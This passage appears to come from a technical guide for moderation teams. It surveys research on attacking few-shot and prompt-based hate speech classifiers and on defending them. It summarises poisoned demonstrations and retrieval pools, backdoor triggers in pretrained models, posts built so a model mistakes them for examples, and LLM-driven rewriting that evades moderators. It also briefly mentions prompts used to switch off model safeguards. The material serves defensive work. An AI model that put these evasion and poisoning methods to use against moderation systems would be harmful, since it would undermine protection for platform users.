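|---|---|---|---|---|
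| 16 | 92.6 / 56.5 | 39.0% | 69.1 / 49.1 | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2 / 55.3 | 40.7% | 75.2 / 49.9 | 33.6% |
| 64 | 94.0 / 54.1 | 42.4% | 76.7 / 47.1 | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2 / 58.8 | 37.6% | 80.8 / 51.7 | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7 / 63.1 | 33.4% | 83.2 / 53.6 | 35.6% |

From 16 to 256 training examples, LM-BFF's drop in accuracy under attack shrank on film reviews and grew on MNLI-m. On both tasks the drop was largest at 64 examples, the number used in the main comparison, so that comparison shows LM-BFF's weakest result. Up to 64, extra examples raised ordinary accuracy but did not improve accuracy under attack, though differences of two or three points could be chance. Beyond 64, accuracy under attack rose by 9 points on film reviews and 6.5 on MNLI-m.

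The results for model size are similar. As ALBERT grew from 12 million to 235 million weights, the drop on film reviews fell from 60.0% to 42.4%. On MNLI-m, the drops from the smallest model to the largest were 37.3%, 35.5%, 41.7% and 38.6%, which show no trend. Accuracy under attack still rose, from 32.9% to 47.1%. The smallest model's drop was low because it was guessing among three answers under attack.

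The choice of pretrained model made the biggest difference. Under LM-BFF training, BERT scored 29.9% on attacked film reviews and RoBERTa 58.8%, though the two are about the same size. That 29-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst training methods on the same task. BERT did badly partly because Wang and colleagues kept attacks that had fooled a BERT classifier. But they also selected attacks against RoBERTa, and it still did best of the three models tested.

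### Why would a few examples and one prompt be fragile?

A classifier trained on little data can learn a coincidental pattern in it. If most of the positive reviews among the 64 happen to mention pizza, the model may treat "pizza" as a sign of praise, with few counterexamples to correct it. An attacker can then exploit that pattern. On this account, iPET helps because the model trains on a wider range of texts, and PET helps because a change that misleads the model under one prompt may not mislead it under the other three. Nookala and colleagues offer these explanations for iPET and PET, and for the first they cite earlier work on image classifiers, where unlabelled data made training more robust.

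The experiment can't confirm either explanation, because the methods differ in too many ways. LM-BFF uses one prompt with demonstrations, while PET uses four prompts without them. No method in the comparison used only one prompt and no demonstrations, so PET's advantage could come from its extra prompts, or the demonstrations could be hurting LM-BFF. LM-BFF also trained for 1,000 steps and each PET model for 250, and the two methods used different label words ("great" and "terrible" versus "good" and "bad").

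Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, isolated some of these factors, and their results suggest the opposite about prompting itself. They trained RoBERTa-base on full datasets, once with an added output layer and once with prompts, and attacked each trained classifier directly with four automatic methods. Prompting raised accuracy under attack by 8 points on average. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the prompted classifier had 42.9% accuracy under one synonym-swapping attack, compared with 28.2% for the classifier with the added layer.

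They then changed one thing at a time. With a single prompt, accuracy on BoolQ was already 35.9%, and it rose to 37.4%, 40.8% and 42.9% as they added a second, third and fourth. On a news-sorting task, accuracy rose less steadily. Adding prompts therefore helps, but about half of the gain on BoolQ came from using a prompt at all. Removing most of the randomly initialised weights from the ordinary output layer raised its score to 37.4%, which suggests that those weights are one source of the weakness. The advantage of prompting disappeared when the researchers started from a model without any pretraining, so prompting apparently helps because it keeps the model doing what it learned in pretraining.

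The prompted classifier also kept its advantage with little data. Trained on only about 60 news articles, it worked well, while the classifier with the added layer learned almost nothing.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nookala and colleagues call LM-BFF less robust than classic few-shot fine-tuning because its accuracy drops proportionally more under attack, but the two methods are about equally accurate after that drop, at 51.3% and 50.9%. The prompted classifiers of Raman and colleagues average over four prompts and use no demonstrations, so they resemble PET, which did well in both studies. Together, the results don't support avoiding prompts, but they are evidence against relying on one prompt and a few dozen examples. They also suggest that demonstrations may reduce robustness.

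Raman and colleagues did not have people filter their attacks. In a check on BoolQ, people answered 85% of the original questions correctly but only 74% of the altered ones, so some of the "successful" attacks had changed the question. The comparison between methods is fair, but the accuracies under attack are probably too low.

### Changing language is not the same as an attack

Earlier work suggested that prompts improve robustness when training examples are few. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another, for instance training on single sentences and testing on long film reviews. With few examples, prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust to this change on average than classic fine-tuning. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and disappeared at about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000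 for inference. For some pairs of datasets, there was no advantage even with few examples. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports a similar advantage for question answering, where models fine-tuned with a prompt on a few examples were more robust than all others that learned by adjusting their weights.

Liu and colleagues start from a premise that opposes the argument about shortcuts. They reason that a model that has seen few examples from a dataset has had little chance to pick up its accidental patterns. Both arguments may be right. A small training set teaches the model few new shortcuts, but it also corrects few of those left over from pretraining. Attackers search for these leftover shortcuts, while ordinary changes in language expose them only by chance.

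Some of the contrast between the results for natural change and for attacks also comes from how the researchers measured robustness. Liu and colleagues compared how well models with the same ordinary accuracy did on the new texts. Nookala and colleagues compared relative drops in accuracy among models whose ordinary accuracy ranged from 66% to 92%. When Raman and colleagues compared classifiers of equal ordinary accuracy under attack, the prompted ones did better there too. So it is too simple to conclude that prompting protects against natural change but weakens a classifier against attackers.

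### Hate speech and larger models

The experiments behind the warning did not include hate speech, and they used a fixed set of attacks rather than adapting them to the classifier under test. All the models had fewer than 400 million weights, far fewer than current LLMs.

Larger classifiers are not reliably harder to fool, and the mixed result for ALBERT recurs in models fifty times larger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on 20,000 examples per task, with sizes from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. To attack each classifier, they used a program to optimise a short string against it, then added the string to the text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion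 weights. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on film reviews and on a task that involved judging which replies are harmful, but not on spam.

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured how much accuracy LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 models lose on AdvGLUE++, a newer set of attacked GLUE sentences. Models with 13 billion weights generally lost more than models with 7 billion, though a bigger loss may partly reflect higher accuracy before the attack. Fine-tuning on mathematics or programming often made models more sensitive to attack. Larger models do seem safer in one respect. In *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), models that could do the task at all tolerated more wrongly labelled examples in the prompt as their capacity grew.

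*MMBERT* (2025) offers direct evidence on hate speech in Chinese. It compares fine-tuned classifiers with LLMs given two example posts in the prompt, using a test set of hate speech that its writers had disguised. MMBERT itself, a fine-tuned model built for this purpose that combines text with other kinds of input, did best. Its macro-F1 was 8.4 points higher than that of the next-best fine-tuned classifier on the disguised posts, but only 1.6 points higher on an ordinary test set. It also outperformed the prompted LLMs, most clearly on disguised text. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the researchers used the test set to choose settings for the rival fine-tuned models, and because the LLMs date from mid-2025 and are well behind those in use now.

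The methods perform more similarly on ordinary posts. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) tests small models on real hate speech and finds that including a few examples in the prompt improves results substantially over including none. It doesn't test attacked posts, so it can't show whether the improvement would hold under attack.

Nobody seems to have repeated the five-way comparison with a current LLM and a hate speech task. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that the general danger persists but that the methods may rank differently. *EvoHarmBench* attacked commercial LLMs but didn't vary how they learned the task, so its results don't help in choosing a method.

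### What each remedy costs

Nookala and colleagues point out that every factor that helped in their experiments has a price. For a moderation team the balance looks roughly like this:

| Remedy | Effect in the experiments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompts | Accuracy under attack 57.2% with PET, against 51.3% with LM-BFF | Four models to train, and four predictions for every post |
| Unlabelled data | 58.1% with iPET, the best of the few-shot methods | Collecting and screening posts; several rounds of training |
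| More examples | From 64 to 256 per class, up 9 points on film reviews and 6.5 on MNLI-m | Four times as many labels |
| A larger model | From 12 to 235 million weights, up 20 points on film reviews and 14 on MNLI-m | Slower and more expensive to run |

Running four models on a million posts a day means four million predictions. Two methods need only one model after training. Schick and Schütze train a final classifier on the combined answers of the others, but the robustness comparison left this step out, and the final classifier might not keep the benefit. Raman and colleagues trained a single model on all four prompts at once. It still has to process each post once per prompt, so decisions take longer. Training it took twice as much computation as normal training, while the versions of adversarial training they compared, which prepare a model by attacking it during training, took five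 to ten times as much.

Unlabelled data is easy to get in the laboratory, where Nookala and colleagues could draw 500 clean texts from GLUE. On a platform, however, users write the unlabelled posts, and some of them are attackers. If a group floods the pool with disguised abuse that the first round of models labels as acceptable, the next round will be trained on those labels. A team that uses iPET should therefore take its unlabelled posts from many accounts and from before a campaign began, and have people check a sample of the machine labels.

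Labeling more examples takes time, which is scarcest during a campaign. For two classes, going from 64 to 256 examples per class means finding and judging 384 more posts. That may take only a few days, and on film reviews it raised accuracy under attack slightly more than switching from LM-BFF to PET did. A team could start with 64 examples and four prompts on the first day and add labels as they come in.

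Each addition means another round of training, which can make the classifier less robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) examines public classifiers that other developers had downloaded and fine-tuned again. After the further fine-tuning, attack success rose by 12.6% on average among models based on BERT, while models based on ELECTRA, a different design, became harder to fool. A team that updates its classifier every week therefore needs to run each new version on its attacked test posts and compare the accuracy with the previous version's.

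## Choosing the prompt and the examples

When a classifier learns from examples in its prompt, its quality depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the examples. A badly chosen example, or one that an attacker has planted, can affect how the classifier labels every post.

### Order, frequency and the last example

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When the prompt contained a negative film review followed by a positive one, a version of the model with 2.7 billion weights classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. With the same two reviews in the opposite order, it classified 51.3% correctly, about as good as guessing. With four examples, reordering alone could move accuracy from 54% to 93%.

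This was partly because GPT-3 favoured whichever label was more common among the examples. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it classified almost 90% of reviews as negative.

Both effects push the scores of all posts in one direction, which matters most for borderline cases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier flags posts as rude when they score above 0.50, and its prompt holds four examples, two labelled "Yes" and two labelled "No". The joke "Only our goalkeeper could lose his keys in an empty room" would score 0.50 on its own. Suppose also that ending the prompt with the two "Yes" examples multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 1.5, while ending it with the two "No" examples divides them by 1.5. The joke then scores 0.60 or 0.40, so the order of the examples determines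 whether the classifier flags it. A plain insult that would score 0.95 on its own gets 0.97 or 0.93, and the classifier flags it either way.

Replacing one example can have the same effect. If the team replaces "The match starts at eight" with "Our striker couldn't find the goal with a map", also labelled "No", the model can compare new posts with a harmless joke about a player. The goalkeeper joke's score might drop from 0.60 to 0.45, so the joke would stay up even in the less favourable order.

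Order affects newer models less, but it still matters. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy typically varied by about 2.0 percentage points when they reordered the same examples and by 2.3 points when they used different ones. On GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), which studies whether models comply with harmful requests, finds that the last examples still have the most influence in models as recent as Gemma 4.

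Two orders of the same examples can have equal accuracy and still disagree about many individual posts, so a variation of two points does not show that order has little effect. Li and colleagues also did not test on hate speech, where borderline cases are common.

A team can search for a good order of examples by testing random orders on labelled items. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on about 250 items was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. However, a good order doesn't transfer well to other data. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. A few-shot team is also unlikely to have 250 labelled posts to spare on the first day of a campaign.

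### Label words and calibration

GPT-3 was also biased toward label words that are common in ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues used it to sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

*Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) compared 25 pairs of label words for detecting hate speech on eight datasets, using older models such as BERT and RoBERTa and no examples. On average, "respectful" and "toxic" did best. But on a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, RoBERTa-large had a macro-F1 of 0.36 with that pair and 0.70 with "positive" and "hateful". The best pair on average can be a poor choice for a particular model and dataset. The paper did not repeat the comparison on the instruction-following models it also tested, so it is unclear how much label words matter for them. The order in which a prompt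 lists the possible labels may also matter. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a finding that ChatGPT favoured the labels listed first.

Calibration can correct a constant lean toward one answer. Zhao and colleagues ran their prompt with a meaningless text, "N/A", in place of the review. An unbiased classifier would have called it positive with a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave 62%. They then divided each label's probability for a real text, *p*, by its probability for the meaningless text, *b*. For a Yes/No question, the corrected score is

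$$q(\text{Yes})=\frac{p(\text{Yes})/b(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})/b(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})/b(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" scores 0.62 for the meaningless text and 0.58 for a post, the post's corrected score is 0.46, and the decision changes from "Yes" to "No". With two classes, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.62.

On film reviews with four examples, calibration raised the small GPT-3's accuracy from 59% to 80%. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, barely improved on that task (from 93.6% to 94.3%) but gained 25 points on sorting news by topic. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists later methods that estimate the lean from random words taken from the task's own texts, or from a batch of inputs. A moderation team should use a fixed batch, because attackers write some of the live posts.

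Calibration has limits in moderation. It assumes that an empty text should score 50%, but an empty post is not hateful, and neither are the vast majority of real posts on most platforms. A team that has labelled posts does better to use them to set the threshold, and to reset it whenever the examples in the prompt change. Calibration also does nothing about a post reworded to lower its score.

### Similar examples helped, definitions mostly didn't

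For hate speech, the most direct comparison of prompts and examples comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026). The thesis used HateCheck, a test of 3,728 English sentences generated mostly from templates. About a third of the sentences are harmless but designed to resemble hateful ones, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it.

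Bateni tested three small models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with two to three billion parameters each) with no definition of hate speech, with HateCheck's definition, and with a structured version that specified details such as which groups count as targets. Bateni tested each prompt both without examples and with eight, which alternated between hateful and harmless. The scores below are averages over models and definitions.

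| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.807 |
| Eight chosen at random | 0.814 |
| Eight chosen to differ from one another | 0.819 |
| The eight most similar to the sentence being judged | 0.900 |

Retrieving similar examples beat every other strategy for every model and definition. The best combination, Llama 3.2 with similar examples and no definition, scored 0.943. It improved mainly on harmless sentences, wrongly flagging 8% of them, compared with 32% across all combinations. The share of hateful sentences missed was 4% in both cases. The models struggled most with abuse aimed at individuals or at groups such as professions, which isn't labelled as hate speech in HateCheck, and with posts that quote hate to denounce it. On average, they classified only 39% of the posts denouncing hate correctly.

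The benefit of retrieval is probably smaller on a real platform. Bateni retrieved the examples from the test set itself, leaving out only the sentence being classified, so many of them came from the same template as that sentence. This is like asking a classifier to judge "This was the best pizza in the city" when its prompt already contains "This was the best pasta in the city" with the correct label. A platform is in a similar position when many accounts post nearly the same text and staff have already labelled some of it. For an unfamiliar kind of post, even the nearest examples may not be similar.

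Definitions clearly helped only Gemma 2, the smallest model, which gained about 7 points from either definition when it had no examples. Otherwise a definition made no significant difference or lowered the score, by up to 4 points. Bateni cites an earlier study in which two somewhat larger models also did best on HateCheck without a definition.

This is weak evidence against written policies. HateCheck follows a common understanding of hate speech, which the models may have learned in training, and the training data of some may have included the test itself. A platform whose rules differ from that understanding has to explain the differences in the prompt. Larger models can also handle a long policy, as Gemini 3.5 did on Bluesky posts. It is safest for a team to test its policy text like any other part of the prompt, and not to assume that adding a definition improves accuracy.

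### Choosing examples with local knowledge

A team can also choose examples by the terms they contain. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2024) had people from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya compile a lexicon of slurs, names of targeted groups, and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts. From pools of 128 labelled tweets in German and in Hindi, the researchers first took the tweets containing a slur or group name, then filled the rest of the training set at random.

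With 96 examples, a classifier fine-tuned on the lexicon's selection scored 0.52 in Hindi, compared with 0.46 for a random selection. In German the scores were 0.55 and 0.53, and the lexicon's selection also gave results that varied much less between draws. Adding the 32 leftover tweets to the chosen 96 lowered the scores. One German leftover contained only an account name but was labelled "hateful". In a small set, removing such noise helps more than adding another example.

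The evidence is modest. All the scores are low, and each is an average of only three draws. With just 32 German examples, selecting them with the lexicon scored worse than selecting them at random (about 0.42 against 0.49).

Choosing posts that name groups also carries a risk. When Maronikolakis and colleagues examined an earlier hate speech model, four of the ten words that most influenced its German predictions were names of targeted groups. If every example that mentions Muslims is hateful, the model may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate and remove ordinary posts by and about Muslims. The examples therefore need to include harmless posts about each group.

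### Tampering with the examples

An attacker who can change the examples doesn't need to change the post being judged. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced attacks of this kind. In *Fooling GPT with Adversarial In-Context Examples for Text Classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation program to make slight changes to the examples, and performance fell by up to 50% although the examples kept their meaning. Staff rereading such a prompt might notice only clumsy wording. He, Xu and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, tested a related attack on models including GPT-4. In all these cases, the attacker must either edit the prompt or write a post that staff later copy into it.

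Retrieval gives attackers more opportunity to interfere, because the examples then come from a pool that may hold thousands of entries. *Class-RAG* (2024), a moderation design built on Llama 3 8B, keeps one library of safe examples and one of unsafe examples, and retrieves the nearest entries from both for every text it classifies. Staff can correct such a system by editing its library, but an intruder can also edit the library to manipulate the system's decisions.

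*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) measured both sides of this on six general language tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives average relative drops in accuracy, shown for retrieval as a range over three ways of finding similar examples.

| What the attacker changed | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
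| The text being judged (average of three attacks) | 59% | 54–55% |
| The wording of the examples | 24% | 28–31% |
| The labels of the examples | 89% | 89–91% |
| Half the pool, replaced with irrelevant texts | 4% | 5–6% |

Retrieval made the classifier slightly harder to fool with an altered text and slightly easier to fool with altered examples. The kind of attack mattered more. Filling half the pool with irrelevant entries hardly reduced accuracy, while wrong labels pushed it far below guessing, so a team with little time should check the labels first. A design that blended the model's answer with a vote among the nearest stored examples did especially badly, losing 77% of its accuracy when the wording was altered. Yu and colleagues also found that a simple defence, adding attacked texts to the pool with their correct labels, cut the success of attacks by 15%.

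Ordinary users can't label entries in a pool, though they can try to influence past decisions that the system stores as labels.

Users can more easily influence the unlabelled posts that iPET trains on. With two classes and the settings of the robustness comparison, the first round adds 256 machine-labelled texts to 128 human-labelled ones. If a tenth of the 256 were disguised abuse that the first models labelled as harmless, roughly 26 wrong labels would enter the training set. It is uncertain how much such a campaign would reduce a hate speech classifier's accuracy.

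### Hidden triggers in a pretrained model

A trigger is a word or phrase that makes a model give a wrong answer wherever it appears. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, planted triggers in pretrained models and searched untouched models for phrases that already worked as triggers. Both kinds still worked after prompt-based fine-tuning for a new task. Conventionally fine-tuned models were not vulnerable to the discovered phrases. A plausible reason is that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves the weaknesses of pretraining along with its strengths.

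An ordinary user can't plant a trigger in a model the team has already downloaded, but almost anyone can upload an altered model to a public repository and wait for a team to download it. Searching for a trigger takes technical skill and a copy of the open-weight model the team uses. Once someone has found one, any account can post it.

Checking labels doesn't catch every trigger. The attack in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) succeeded almost every time, even though all the poisoned training examples had correct labels. The trigger was the wording of the prompt. Small training sets offer some protection. *BadPrompt* (2022), which studies prompts made of learned numbers instead of words, describes the shortage of examples as a serious obstacle for the attacker. All three studies used models that are now several generations old.

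### Posts that the model mistakes for examples

The most worrying recent result requires only an account on the platform. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers without seeing the prompt, the model or any of its responses. Their strongest class of attack works because the model receives the examples and the user's post as one continuous text, so it can misidentify which part it is supposed to judge.

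A toxicity classifier built from Llama 3.1 8B with 32 examples caught 88% of toxic comments before the attack and none afterwards. The catch rate of DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model from August 2025, fell from 84% to about 2%. Older attacks that alter letters or words, prepared on a stand-in model, lowered the Llama classifier's catch rate by at most 8 points. Size did help against another class of attack, in which the post contains false statements about itself. Those attacks lowered the catch rate by 69 points for Llama and 8 points for DeepSeek.

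The altered posts are longer than ordinary ones and look odd, so a length limit or an attentive reader would stop some of them. The models also predate the current generation, and newer ones may separate instructions from user text more reliably. A team should test whether its model does so before relying on it.

Changes to the prompt repaired much of the damage. He, Huang and colleagues added attacked examples with correct labels, replaced the usual markers between examples with random strings that outsiders can't guess, and inserted a warning. The added examples cut the success rate of false statements on toxicity from 62% to 5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points. The random markers cut the success of the strongest attack by up to 99% on a task of detecting illegal advertising. Combining defences kept the loss of accuracy below 5%. If the loss were the same on real traffic, even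 2.4 points would mean 24,000 more mistakes per million posts, so the team should check whether the extra errors fall on harmless posts.

### Who can reach what

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records whether the attacker in each study trained the poisoned model or only supplied data for it. The same distinction applies to attacks on prompts and examples.

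| Attack | Access it needs | Open to an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples in the prompt | Editing rights, or a post that staff copy | Only if staff use recent posts as examples |
| Wrong labels in a retrieval pool | Control over labels or past decisions | Not directly; possibly through false reports |
| Poisoned unlabelled posts | Posting while the team collects data | Yes |
| Planted trigger | Altering a model that the team later downloads | No, but outsiders can publish models |
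| Discovered trigger | A copy of the model to search, then an account | Yes, once someone has found it |
| Post mistaken for an example | An account | Yes |

### A procedure for the prompt

1. **Fix the examples and give each version a number.** One version covers the instructions, examples, order, label words, model and threshold, because a change to any of them can alter decisions. With retrieval the examples differ from post to post, so the team freezes the pool instead. Two people approve each change, and the old version stays ready for use.

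2. **Record where every example came from.** The record gives the author's account, the date, who labelled the post and under which policy. A second person labels it without seeing the first answer. Pretrained models need a record too, with a download from the original publisher and a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed.

3. **Never let user posts become examples automatically.** Staff can draw on recent posts, but they should take them from unrelated accounts and rewrite them in their own words where the exact wording doesn't matter. Rewriting also removes small alterations that an attacker may have optimised.

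4. **Balance the examples.** Each class gets the same number, in alternating order. For each group that users often attack, the prompt needs at least one hateful and one harmless post, and for each dialect common on the platform it needs harmless posts labelled by people who speak it. Ten groups already require 20 examples, which is about where the Llama classifier in *ICL-Evader* stopped improving. DeepSeek V3.1 did best with none, so a team with a large model should test that option as well.

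5. **Compare several prompts.** Three or four wordings, with different label words, go through the same ordinary and attacked test posts. If the budget allows, the live system can average their answers, as PET does.

6. **Repeat the test with the examples reordered.** Twenty random orders and 250 labelled posts take 5,000 predictions, which is cheap. Besides the lowest accuracy, the team should count the posts whose decision changes with the order. If 12 of the 250 change, then almost 5% of decisions depend on something that has nothing to do with the post, and those posts belong with a human reviewer. The count should also be broken down by group and dialect, since a stable average can hide a group whose harmless posts come down in half the orders.

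## Testing and strengthening the classifier against rewritten posts

A classifier that gives the same answer regardless of the order of its examples can still fail when a user rewrites a post to evade it. Teams can test for this at three levels of difficulty, but a good result at one level is weak evidence of a good result at the next.

### From held-out posts to adaptive attacks

The easiest test is to run the classifier on held-out posts, which the team labelled and set aside before choosing the prompt and examples. This measures how often the classifier errs on posts from users who aren't trying to fool it.

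A fixed adversarial set is a harder test because it contains texts already altered to fool classifiers. AdvGLUE is one such set for general language tasks, and DynaHate, with about 41,000 English texts, is one for hate speech. The texts never change, so they are useful for comparing versions of a classifier, but they were designed to fool classifiers other than the one being tested. Once a team has trained on the set or copied examples from it into the prompt, a high score may only mean that the classifier has already seen the texts.

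In an adaptive test, the tester revises each post after seeing the result. The success rate depends on the tester's skill, the number of attempts and what the tester can see.

Jian and colleagues compared a fixed test with an adaptive one on the same 5,002 Chinese posts. Every post had already evaded a platform's moderation, so the collection is a fixed adversarial set. Seven leading LLMs missed 38.4% of the posts as users had written them. After twelve rounds of rewriting, 80.3% evaded detection with their meaning intact, according to the model that scored them. Running only the fixed test would therefore have understated the miss rate by more than half.

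### When a rewrite counts as an attack

A rewritten post is a valid attack only if the classifier mislabels it and people still read the same meaning in it. Suppose a tester changes the complaint "The soup was cold" to "The soup was cool", and the classifier switches from "negative" to "positive". Many readers would also take the new sentence as praise, so the classifier has made no mistake. Likewise, if rewriting a hateful post removes its target or its hostility, the post should stay up, and a classifier that allows it has not been fooled.

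Rewriting falls into four broad classes, which make different demands on a classifier.

| Class | What the writer changes | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and symbols | Characters inside a word | To recognise the damaged word |
| Synonyms | Single words, for others with a similar meaning | To judge the sentence without relying on particular words |
| Coded terms | A word, for one whose hostile sense only some readers know | Current knowledge of how a community talks |
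| Implication | The whole statement, so that no single word is hostile | To work out what the post suggests |

The people who check the rewrites also face different problems with each class. Anyone can understand a word despite a typo, but a reader from outside the community may think a coded term is harmless. When hostility is implied, readers may agree on what a post means but disagree about whether it breaks the rules. A policy that removes only explicit dehumanisation allows much implied hostility, so a classifier that lets it through may be applying the policy correctly.

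### Twelve rounds against leading LLMs

*EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026, contains roughly 1,000 posts in each of five categories: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users to other services. Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 with similar meanings and disguises, then looked for one reusable rewriting strategy per cluster.

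After each round of rewriting and moderation, the rewriting model compared each new version with the original and rated from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning had survived. It also proposed a better strategy, which the program kept only if the cluster's score rose. The score is

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,c_i$$

where *n* is the number of posts in the cluster, *b* is 1 if the post got past the moderator and 0 if it did not, and *c* is the rating for meaning, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published success rates are simpler. A post counts if it got through and *c* is at least 0.5.

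In a cluster of four posts, for example, three might get through with meaning ratings of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, while the moderator blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The success rate is also 50%, because the post rated 0.25 has lost too much of its meaning to count as a success.

| Moderator | Missed as written, all categories | Success after twelve rounds, all categories | Success after twelve rounds, abuse only |
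|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Abuse is the category closest to hate speech, and for these models it was the hardest to disguise. The choice of model also mattered most for abuse, with 32 points between the best and the worst. Small open-weight models did much worse. Attacks on six versions of three such models succeeded 91.2% of the time overall and 95.3% on abuse. A team that runs a small model to save money therefore can't assume that abuse is harder to disguise than other categories.

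### How far to trust the 80%

Because these posts had already evaded moderation once, the success rate for an ordinary hateful post would probably be lower. The twelve rounds also don't account for all of the 80.3%, because the models had missed 38.4% of the posts before any rewriting. Even if all of those count among the successes, at least 68% of the posts the models had caught at first evaded detection after rewriting.

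The moderators also raised the number of misses by instructing each model to let a post pass when the evidence was unclear, to protect ordinary users. This affects both figures but can't explain the gap between them, because the instructions were the same before and after rewriting. Jian and colleagues did not test harmless posts, so it is unknown how many more posts a stricter instruction would have caught or how many harmless ones it would have removed.

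Using a model to judge meaning is a more serious weakness. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and found the harmful meaning intact in 84% of those the model had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected. If these shares hold for the seven leading models, people would count between 67% and 82% of the posts as successful attacks, depending on how many of the rejected rewrites had got past the moderator. Jian and colleagues' result is near the top of that range, although they call it a conservative lower bound.

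The judging model was also given the original post beside the rewrite, while people on a platform see only the rewrite. A disguise that is easy to decode with the original at hand may be meaningless without it. Advertising rewrites could pass with a rating of 3 out of 5, which the scoring guide describes as needing considerable reasoning to decode.

The result also depends a lot on which model rewrites the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter, 39.9% with the smaller Qwen3-32B, and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. On abuse, the three rates were 48.3%, 24.0% and 1.2%. GPT-5.5 is a capable writer, but for 79% of the requests it refused, returned a warning or produced a version that broke no rules. The moderator was equally vulnerable in all three runs, so a team that tests with a rewriter that often refuses or softens posts will underestimate how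 vulnerable its moderator is.

The test posts also differ from hate speech on an English-language platform, since they are all Chinese and the abuse category mixes discrimination with plain insults and curses. Most of the seven models already have successors. The 80% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system. The comparison before and after rewriting is much more reliable, because the success rate roughly doubled for each of the seven models.

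### Detectors with full training sets fail too

Shen and colleagues attacked hate speech detectors with texts written by LLMs. They had six models write about 34 identity groups, often with prompts designed to switch off the models' safeguards, then labelled the 7,838 texts by hand and found 3,641 hateful. Eight detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, reached F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.86 on these texts, but between 0.54 and 0.74 on comments written by people.

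Most of these classifiers are fully trained. One of the open models was trained on DynaHate and another on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 labelled posts. Any weakness they show under attack is therefore not unique to few-shot methods.

For the attacks, Shen and colleagues chose 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and an open model called TweetHate had all caught. Programs then altered each text, using the detector's score as a guide. The most successful program swapped words for synonyms and got 96.6% to 97.5% of the texts through, depending on the detector.

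Three annotators then checked up to 30 texts for each combination of attack and detector to see whether each altered version was still as hateful as the original and aimed at the same group. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of texts that passed both checks. The ranges cover the three detectors.

| Type of alteration | Got past the detector | Of those, still as hateful | Passed both checks |
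|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 73–78% | 76–88% | 59–64% |
| Synonyms | 97–98% | 73–93% | 71–90% |
| Synonyms, leaving group names alone | 85–96% | 95–100% | 81–95% |
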